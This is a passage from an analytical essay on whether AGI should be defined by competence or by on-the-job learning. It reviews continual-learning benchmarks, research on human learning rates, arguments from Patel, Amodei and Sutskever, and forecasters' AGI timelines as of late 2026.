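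In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, with slightly revised figures. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context and Claude Code tied with a gain of 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 had moved ahead of plain context, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The newest model was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, so the results give no direct evidence about Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or any other model from the second half of the year.

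Plain context may have done well partly because the test is short. The longest sequence has 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues accept that people may want to use such systems for much longer. When a job no longer fits in the context window, the system has to select what to keep, and a good memory system would then help more. The benchmark also does not yet include any system that learns by changing its weights.

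The average also hides large differences between tasks. With experience, Sonnet 4.6 forecast sales better by the third problem and steadily built up a map of the radio channels. It learned little in poker or in the codebase. In the medical studies it scored close to zero with or without experience, apparently because of misleading correlations in the data, although the specialists had judged the pattern learnable. In the database task, much of the gain reflected the poor results of the version without experience, which often scored zero.

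Asawa and colleagues also split the gain at the points where conditions change. The gain on the first problem after a change measures how much old knowledge still helps, and the gain on later problems measures how quickly the system adapts. ACE and plain GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on the first problem, so they were largely learning each set of conditions anew. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most knowledge but adapted less well. Systems also tended to keep early wrong beliefs after feedback contradicted them.

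A normalized gain of 25.4% means that the best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. No learner could reach 100%, because experience cannot help on the first problem. Suppose a person gained nothing on the first four of the 12 sales forecasts while working out the pattern, then made perfect forecasts on the rest. Their normalized gain would be 8/12, or 67%. Without results from real people, we can't tell whether 25% is far below human learning or close to it.

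### The Continual Learning Exam

The CLE Team's benchmark, described in *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles and have five levels of connected work each. In one task, the agent does the work of an engineer who maintains the processor inside a company's chip. It compares the processor with a newer version, measures the effect of a known bug, adapts the fix, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers who bought earlier chips. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed.

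The team tested 17 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, all with frozen weights. Each went through all 120 tasks in the same order and could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. In one trial, an agent had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad part of the marking scheme it had failed on and could revise its work once.

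Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, clearing 42.2% of levels with one attempt and 47.7% with feedback and a revision. With feedback, it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median system cleared 5.3 percentage points more levels with feedback than with one attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 improved much more, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and one system got slightly worse.

These are completion scores, and a system could get them without learning anything. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, regardless of what it had done before, would on average clear 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what Opus 5 did in the trial with feedback. Opus 5 may still have learned, because later levels have longer checklists and may be harder, so an agent might have to learn just to keep its pass rate steady.

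The rise of 5.3 points doesn't settle whether agents learned from the feedback, because the trial with feedback also gave them another attempt. Some would have passed on a second try without feedback, and each new submission is marked afresh. The marker is an AI agent that agreed with human judges on 96.9% of checklist items in a sample. To pass a level, a submission must satisfy all of its items, of which there are about 27. If the marker's errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one item in more than half of all levels. Its errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely smaller, but some agents may have passed on the second attempt with work that should have passed on the first.

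The CLE Team says an experiment could isolate learning by repeating the run with each agent's stored knowledge reset before every task and everything else unchanged. The difference between the two runs would be a gain in the sense that Asawa and colleagues use, but the main results do not include it. The exam would also allow a test of learning within a task, because testers can start an agent at level 4 with the necessary files from earlier levels and could compare it with an agent that had worked through those levels itself.

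A comparison between two programs for running agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, comes a little closer. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in the trial with feedback, compared with 16.8% for OpenClaw. The software around a model can evidently matter more than the chance to revise. But this software also handles tools and files, so its memory may explain only part of the difference.

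*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that addresses a different weakness. If the tasks in a sequence have little in common, even an excellent learner will show no gain, and a tester may wrongly blame its memory. The benchmark therefore uses sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which a solution, a piece of evidence or a method from an earlier task is useful in a later one. Ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee this, did little to separate good memory designs from bad ones, while AGENTCL's sequences separated them more clearly.

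*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same logic to AI research. It gives agents a series of machine-learning projects, in which they form ideas, run code and choose a final solution within a fixed budget. It measures how what an agent keeps from one project affects its starting point, exploration and result on the next.

### Fast learning in short games

In the small, unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a current model learns faster than the typical person. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Models often beat a level without understanding why, so they could not use that success later in the game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

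In the standard setup, which gave the lower score, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the gap was widest at the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with notes and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. The difference shows how much written notes can leave out, even in a short game and even though Astra had invented a compact shorthand for them, but it is not strictly a gain because both setups let the model keep some experience.

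ARC Prize took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had one attempt at a game and received the same information as the AI. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out everyone who failed makes the baseline somewhat demanding. In a run at the highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

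ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is almost the learning definition. It still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed, with fixed goals and consistent rules, while the real world is complex and open-ended.

ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly one every ten minutes. In a game that short, a system can keep nearly everything in view. It never has to recall a rule weeks later, notice that the rule has changed or apply it in a different setting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts an improvement as continual learning only if it survives delay and interference, remains open to revision, and carries over beyond the episodes the system remembers. An immediate improvement on one task does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

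Suppose an agent needs 20 entries to learn the conventions of a new ledger and a person needs 40. If the agent starts from nothing each month, it will need 240 entries over a year. The person needs 40 in the first month and perhaps 5 in each later month to refresh their memory, or 95 in all. The agent learns twice as fast but needs about two and a half times as much experience over the year.

The benchmarks also differ in feedback. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the result of a move appears at once and is the same every time. In the medical task of Continual Learning Bench, the data contain misleading patterns, and each new study may define its terms differently. A system that finds exact rules quickly can still draw poor conclusions from noisy evidence.

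But some of the contrast may come from comparing models of different ages. Neither Continual Learning Bench nor the main results of the Continual Learning Exam include Astra. Opus 4.7, which has published results on both ARC-AGI-3 and Continual Learning Bench, shows the opposite pattern. It had almost no success in the ARC-AGI-3 games but a normalized gain of 19.5% across Continual Learning Bench's sequences of work. Astra might do much better on those sequences than any system tested so far. There is good reason to expect that learning a short game and learning a job are different abilities, but no one has yet measured the difference directly in the same leading model.

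### How fast people learn

Of these benchmarks, only ARC-AGI-3 has a published human baseline. The main results of the Continual Learning Exam compare AI systems only with one another. The data company Snorkel AI is helping to measure human performance on some Continual Learning Bench tasks. The learning definition requires human baselines, but people start with different levels of prior skill.

Studies of students suggest that most of the difference in their performance may come from where they start. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger et al., 2023) analysed 1.3 million answers from online courses in mathematics, science and languages. Before any practice, students in the lower half of a course got about 55% of questions right, and those in the upper half about 75%. Both groups improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points each time they had a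 chance to practise a skill.

In the statistical model, this rate is 0.1 per opportunity in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If mastery means getting 80% right, a student who starts at 75% needs about 3 opportunities and one who starts at 55% needs about 12, even though both learn at the same rate. The learning definition counts the experience needed to reach a standard, so its result depends heavily on which human newcomer a tester picks.

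Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students working on six topics in school mathematics. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that college chemistry students with weaker mathematics started further behind but learned at almost the same rate as the others.

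Critics doubt that the rates are so alike. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that the method assumes students learn nothing from the lesson before the practice. A student who picks up most of a topic from the lesson will appear to have started with more knowledge, when they actually learned faster. Changing how much of each student's practice goes into the same model also more than doubled the estimated spread in learning rates, while the estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. Simpson and colleagues themselves warn that the model is new and that researchers should not yet accept its estimates without qualification.

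The online courses also provided unusually good conditions for learning, with immediate feedback, hints and plenty of practice. Stern (2017), in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, argues that people differ enormously in their ability to learn, and that these differences become obvious during school, if not earlier. Stern's claim and the similar learning rates in the courses could both be right if good teaching hides differences that appear when people have to work things out for themselves. A new bookkeeper gets few hints, so the courses are weak evidence that all new bookkeepers learn at about the same speed.

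Psychologists have also asked whether the ability to learn is one trait. Herbert Woodrow gave the best-known negative answer in 1946. As Stake recounts, Woodrow had people practise activities such as adding numbers, rearranging letters into words and crossing out letters according to complicated instructions, then fitted a learning curve to each person's results. How fast someone improved at one activity was a poor predictor of how fast they improved at another. Even between closely matched tasks, the correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both. Woodrow concluded that people have separate learning abilities for separate tasks.

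Stake thought these activities were too narrow to support such a broad conclusion, so he gave schoolchildren twelve more varied tasks, including memorising words, finding a way through a maze and understanding a story. The speed at which a child's performance levelled off on one task still correlated only weakly with the speed on the others, typically between 0 and 0.2, and Stake concluded that learning ability "does not appear to be a unitary trait". Each task took less than an hour, so neither study shows whether people who learn one job quickly over several months would also learn another quickly.

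These low correlations are compatible with Koedinger and colleagues' finding. If people differ only a little in how fast they learn, most of the measured differences will come from chance or the particular task and will not carry over to the next one. Whatever the explanation, a tester cannot measure people on one kind of task and use the result as the human standard for another. The players in ARC Prize's sessions provide a fair comparison for Astra's learning of small games, but judging how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar database requires giving people the same database.

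## Whether one ability brings the other

If competence and learning ability each quickly led to the other, the two definitions of AGI would soon apply to the same systems, and it would hardly matter which one people used. The largest laboratories mostly start from competence and train skills into a model before release, while Sutskever would start from learning ability and let the system pick up its skills at work.

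### Training skills in beforehand

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if AGI is close, it makes little sense for laboratories to teach models skills such as Excel in advance. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not near. People don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. He quotes Beren Millidge, who notes that laboratories pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to the old expert systems, which put specialists' reasoning directly into code.

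Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But developers still have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

At a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist, Patel realized why he disagreed with the optimists. The biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the model would have to learn how macrophages look on this particular lab's slides, and that the lab's next small task would need another round of training. Human workers are valuable because they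 don't need this kind of training for every part of their job.

Whether such training is worth its cost depends on how many people will use the result. If it costs F to train a skill that is worth v a year to each of N users, the training pays for itself within a year when

N · v > F

If F is $200,000 and v is $2,000, the skill needs more than 100 users. Millions of people use web browsers, but only one lab may prepare its slides in exactly this way. Patel accepts that training a model once to use browsers and terminals makes sense. He thinks people underrate how much of a job is like the macrophage task, because workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and these change from day to day.

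His argument depends on F staying high. In a comment on Patel's June essay, Greenblatt suggested that a training loop run by the AI itself could probably handle the podcast tasks. If that cut the cost to $500, it would be worth training the model to recognise macrophages for a single lab. The biologist would still have to label examples, and her time might cost more than the computing if the model needed 5,000 labels where a new technician needed 50. But a system that noticed it could not recognise macrophages, asked for a few labels and trained itself would be learning on the job. If training became cheap enough, the two things Patel contrasts would no longer differ.

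The dilemma also leaves out timing. A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still sensibly sell one that uses Excel this year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a post on LessWrong, argues more bluntly that laboratories train skills in because that clearly works, while learning on the fly doesn't. It also raises the question of what would happen to a model's lessons when a new model replaces it two months later. Notes could pass to the new model, but lessons stored in the old weights would be much harder to keep.

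### The case that competence is enough

Some researchers think AI could do most white-collar work with trained-in skills, without any better way of learning. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel in 2025 that even if AI progress stopped, white-collar tasks would be automated within five years, because it is easy enough to collect data on them. Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

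Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in his February 2026 conversation with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that Anthropic uses practice environments to give a model a wide range of experience from which it will generalise, not to cover every skill it might need. He compared this to the early history of language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to develop the same way as it spreads from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

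Amodei thought that this training, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that continual learning "might not be a barrier at all". He allowed that there might be gaps. Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Transformer quotes him saying in August 2025 that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". He therefore makes two claims, that models may not need this ability and that developers may soon supply it, and Patel's dilemma is a problem for him only if both are wrong.

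Amodei's main example was programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code, and that users of its coding agent seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. A new employee might take six months to understand a codebase, he said, but the model reads it into its context window. Patel objected that a codebase is a written memory, which few other jobs have. This is a good objection, because the example shows only that reading can replace months of learning when the lessons are written down. For video editing, Amodei imagined an AI that would study Patel's earlier interviews, viewers' reactions and the history of edits, and question him and his staff. That would recover much of what an editor knows, though Patel could answer only the questions the AI asked.

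Broad training also shortens the time a system needs to learn a familiar kind of job. If broad training raised system B's starting score from 20 to 70, B would reach the standard of 80 in about 320 hours instead of 1,000, with no change in its learning rate.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel gives the optimists' answer to the complaint that models learn inefficiently. Models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but training happens once and is spread over billions of user sessions. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens and is used a billion times has trained on 15,000 tokens per use, about the length of a very long magazine article. According to another post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person needs some 200 million tokens of language to grow up and cannot copy the result into anyone else.

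The same post suggests that larger models might learn more efficiently without any new method. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion weights, which is 20 times fewer. Nobody knows whether one connection is equivalent to one weight, but if it is, models 10 to 100 times larger might reach human-level sample efficiency.

Progress in 2026 gives Amodei some support. Models became far better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within months, although their weights stayed frozen. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. He added that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them, and that the model still falls well behind people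 in important areas. Competence has therefore improved greatly without on-the-job learning, but mostly in the part of work where Patel would expect it.

### Automated researchers and the missing method

Competence might also lead to learning ability indirectly. If laboratories trained models to do AI research as well as Sutskever does, a million copies could look for the learning method that people have not found. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also argues that automating Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so he takes the laboratories' spending on such skills as a sign that they expect models to keep learning poorly at work. That is weak evidence, since laboratories can earn money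 now from a model that makes good slides, whatever they expect later.

Greenblatt thinks that fully automated AI research will probably come before models match the sample efficiency of the best people. In his comment on Patel's essay, he expects models to make up for poor learning by building their own practice environments, using a lot of computation when feedback is scarce, and learning from far more data than any person could, since every copy of a model benefits from a single round of learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, expects research to speed up once AI systems program better than the best people. Flexible learning on the job might then arrive within a year, even if it would otherwise have seemed several years away.

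Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* reaches a similar conclusion while accepting much of Patel's premise. It predicts that the first AI systems to match people at AI research will be more numerous and think faster, but will generalise less well and need more examples. A shortage of human data might make each step of progress take 50% longer. Steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would then take 18, 9 and 4½, so progress would be slower but still accelerate.

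Patel's disbelief is harder to share after 2026. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had also defeated people for generations, so an AI evidently does not need to learn as a child does to solve a famous problem that people could not. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof for certain, and everything needed to find one is public or can be worked out. Testing whether a system will still know a job after six months takes much longer.

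Researchers do have some quick tests of learning. The systems in Continual Learning Bench cost between $18 and $63 a run, so an automated researcher could try 10,000 small changes for less than a million dollars, but it might find methods that suit the benchmark and little else. New kinds of model are also expensive to train at full size, though Sutskever doubts that this expense matters in early research. He told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, on two graphics chips, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on no more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after people had validated it with more and more computing power.

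In Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects the greatest short-term gains on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Finding a better way to learn probably needs new ideas, and the result is hard to check, so progress on these software tasks may not lead to better learning ability.

AI is nevertheless speeding up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands a growing share of development to AI systems, but says that they cannot yet design and develop their own successors without people. So far this has given the public more competent models, but not one that learns a job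 over months as a person does. The next step may also depend on law, since in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.

### From learning to competence

A system that can learn any job will become competent at the one it is given, provided its employer tolerates the early mistakes. Sutskever expects such a period for the AI he compares to a 15-year-old, and employers already accept a similar one from people. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, notes that many employees are not profitable for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four more of residency, which loses money. An employer may be less patient with a machine if another company sells one that already knows the work.

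In the interview with Sutskever, Patel saw two ways such a learner might become much more than a good employee. It might become better than people at AI research and improve its own learning method. Or one model could pool what its copies learned in different jobs, and so come to do every job in the economy without any further advance in how models learn. In his June essay, Patel called this second possibility a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

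By Greenblatt's figures, one large training run uses as much computation as about 3,300 human lifetimes, so a learner as efficient as a person would soon be far beyond any person. If a lifetime here means 30 years, that is nearly 900 million hours, enough for 1,000 hours of practice in each of almost 900,000 jobs. The list that systems A and B faced had only 100 jobs.

The result is very sensitive to the cost of learning, and Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think.

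| Computation needed, compared with Greenblatt's figure for the brain | Lifetimes of learning in one training run |
|---|---|
| The same | 3,300 |
| 100 times as much | 33 |
| 10,000 times as much | One third |

In the last row, an entire training run would not be enough to bring up one person, and computing would have to get cheaper for years before the system surpassed people.

The sum also holds only if there is enough to learn from. Written knowledge is plentiful, since 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times the language a person needs. Experience at work is much scarcer. A training run can include 1,000 hours of an employer's reactions to drafts only if somebody spent those hours reacting. Learning at work would supply that experience, but only as fast as the work happens.

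Running many copies can speed this up. If 125 copies keep books for different firms and pool what they learn, they collect 1,000 hours of practice in one eight-hour day. But they will not find out that day whether their tax returns were right, because the tax office may take months to reply. Amodei made the same point to Patel about medicine. Even if AI invents cures, someone has to make the drugs and get them through regulators, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine appeared.

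In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also expects diminishing returns from more copies. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth probably nothing important that the others had missed. Suppose one kind of dispute with a client comes up once in 100,000 working days. A thousand copies would meet it after about 100 days on average. A million copies would meet it about ten times on the first day and learn little from nine of those cases. Extra copies help the model see nearly everything sooner, but after that they mostly do more work.

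Sutskever expects a period of very rapid economic growth from such learners but would not say how rapid. He told Patel that the world is really big and that its parts move "at a different speed", and he expects faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. Learning ability would therefore lead to competence more reliably than the reverse. A learner might take days to acquire skills with instant feedback, and years to acquire those that depend on courts, patients or annual accounts.

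### Slow adoption or a missing ability

Companies use AI much less than one would expect from its test scores. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the economic impact seemed "dramatically behind" the test results. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He suspects that laboratories unintentionally design their training around the tests, and that models generalise too poorly for the results to carry over to ordinary work.

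In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel attributes firms' limited use of AI to abilities the models lack, and calls the explanation that firms are merely slow to adopt new technology "cope". He borrows a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants manage to join an economy at once. An AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring it would also be less risky, since every copy of a tested model is the same. Patel argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for models that capable, and that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low.

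That last figure looks too high. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and Patel estimates that people earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Total wages were therefore about 5,000 times the revenue of this one company, and the ratio is smaller when other companies' revenue is included. The gap was also closing fast. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, though he did not expect that rate to last forever. Because sales grew about a hundredfold in two years while the company's models still had frozen weights, the lack of on-the-job learning cannot have held back most of that revenue.

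Amodei agrees with Patel that the models are not yet AGI, but thinks that slow adoption is real too. Claude Code is easy to install and the same for everyone, yet he told Patel that large companies adopt such products many months later than start-ups. They have to get approval from lawyers, pass security and compliance checks, and explain to managers how 3,000 developers will use the tool. This delay is good evidence for his view, because a difference in the model cannot explain why one firm adopts it later than another. It does less to explain why firms that have already adopted AI still hire people.

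Patel asked Amodei about a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done in codebases they knew well. Amodei answered that the gains at Anthropic were unambiguous. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He now calls AI the main reason for faster progress, so the study is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. Programming is also a poor test of learning. It has written records, easily checked results and tools that are quick to install, so both explanations predict that AI would spread there first.

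Zvi doubts that AI has to fit into jobs designed for people. He thinks that even without continual learning, 2025's models could have transformed the economy, because companies would gradually rebuild their work around what the models do well. He would put examples of Patel's style into the context window and write the reason for each improvement into the code, where the model will read it.

Much of the time such rebuilding takes goes into work that a better learner would do for itself. To use system A as a bookkeeper, a firm has to find and write down its unwritten rules, and do so again when they change. System B would ask, make some mistakes and remember the answers. A missing ability causes the delay with A, though from outside it looks like slow adoption. Legal review and security checks would hold up both systems. As more firms get through those checks, the test of this explanation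 will be whether AI spreads as far in jobs with few written records as it has in programming.

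## The dates each definition gives

If on-the-job learning is what AI lacks, a system that learns as people do should arrive later than one that is merely good at a lot of work. Dates from different people can't show this clearly, because an optimist may expect human-like learning sooner than a sceptic expects broad competence. Group averages have a similar problem. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that an average can move simply because different people are answering. The best evidence therefore comes from people who have given dates for both abilities.

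### Two dates from the same person

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would reach each of two milestones. By 2028, it would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

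Zvi reprints a comment that Daniel Kokotajlo left on the essay. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028, a task he thought was roughly as hard as the tax job. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of that year, because he expected automated research to speed everything up.

| | Tax job, or an equivalent | Learning any white-collar job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
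| Patel | 2028 | 2032 | About four years |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2028 | End of 2028 | Less than a year |

Kokotajlo and Patel nearly agree on when AI will acquire competence, but mostly disagree on how soon learning will follow. Kokotajlo's date for learning is four years earlier than Patel's, so comparing only those dates would overstate their disagreement about AI in general. Zvi was inclined to bet that AI would reach both milestones before Patel's dates, though he wanted the terms of the 2032 bet spelled out. Greenblatt shared Patel's date of 2032 as the year when things would go "crazy".

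A week of tax work is much less than AGI, however. Patel also doubted that AI could do most white-collar work without better learning, so he could hardly expect the work to come before the learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* estimates that human-level continual learning will take another 5 to 10 years, and "actual AGI" a decade or two. If AGI there means his competence standard of automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, Patel expected competence to come after learning, though the essay does not always use the term in that sense.

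### Single dates from other people

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a human, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Under his forecast, systems could therefore grow more competent for many years without meeting the learning definition.

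According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), Karpathy had said a month earlier that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, said in January 2025 that it was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026.

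The newest dates come from two of Patel's posts in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) introduces a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

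| Who | When | Milestone | Definition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Competence | As early as 2026 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | All the cognitive abilities people have | Both | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that actually work, like an employee or intern | Both | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learns as well as a human, then surpasses humans | Learning | 2030 to 2045 |
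| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Learning | Early to mid-2030s |
| Patel | December 2025 | "Actual AGI" | Both | Within a decade or two |
| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | Almost all cognitive tasks a person can do | Competence | Already here |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Continual learning solved | Learning | Good chance by 2027 or 2028 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, with no stated test | Unclear | Already here, in his personal view |
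| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | Competence | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Competence | 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Competence | 2040 (median) |

Predicted dates for AGI defined as competence run from "already here" to 2040, and those for AGI defined as learning ability run from 2027 to 2045. These ranges overlap so much that someone's definition is a poor guide to their date. The date depends more on how demanding their milestone is. Chen and colleagues accept a system that can do what an ordinary person can, while Patel now requires one that matches the best expert in every field.

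The stricter competence milestones also include learning. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Learning an unfamiliar job is presumably one of those tasks, so a system that learned much more slowly than top experts would not qualify. This kind of competence therefore cannot arrive long before human-level learning.

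### Who moved in 2026

Patel's forecast changed the most. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought that AI as good as the best people at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He says he changed his mind after watching AI's progress in areas where results are easy to check. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that this limits their productivity.

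His new forecast nevertheless implies an earlier date for learning. A top video editor can learn a new client's tastes within months. If AI matches the best editors by 2030, it should be able to do the same, two years earlier than he originally bet.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier. His median for an intelligence explosion was 2027 while he was writing *AI 2027* and 2028 by the time he replied to Patel. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he explained that his group had improved its model and that AI agents were not quite as good as he had expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

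The shift is less optimistic than it looks, because the milestone had changed too. In 2025 he had dated a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, to early 2028. Even after he moved his forecast earlier in the spring of 2026, he expected the easier milestone slightly later than he had expected the harder one. His group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that 75% of that pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or voluntary delays would push the actual dates back.

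Other people moved the same way:

- Karpathy reversed his low opinion of agents within two months. In December 2025, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. This was a judgement about programming, so it does not necessarily replace his ten-year estimate for agents that can do an employee's whole job.
- Greenblatt almost doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, in a 2026 post for Redwood Research.
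- Wiblin shortened his own estimate by about a year. In July 2026 he thought fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, unless development slows. Patel's summary appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

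None of these people changed their dates because a machine had begun to learn a job as a person does. Wiblin writes that when coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, he could see no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning. The agents had improved through more training and computation. The evidence of 2026 has therefore moved competence dates directly, but it has moved learning dates only for people who, like Kokotajlo, expect automated researchers to solve continual learning.

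### How the wording moves a date

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than most people in the table. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

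- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

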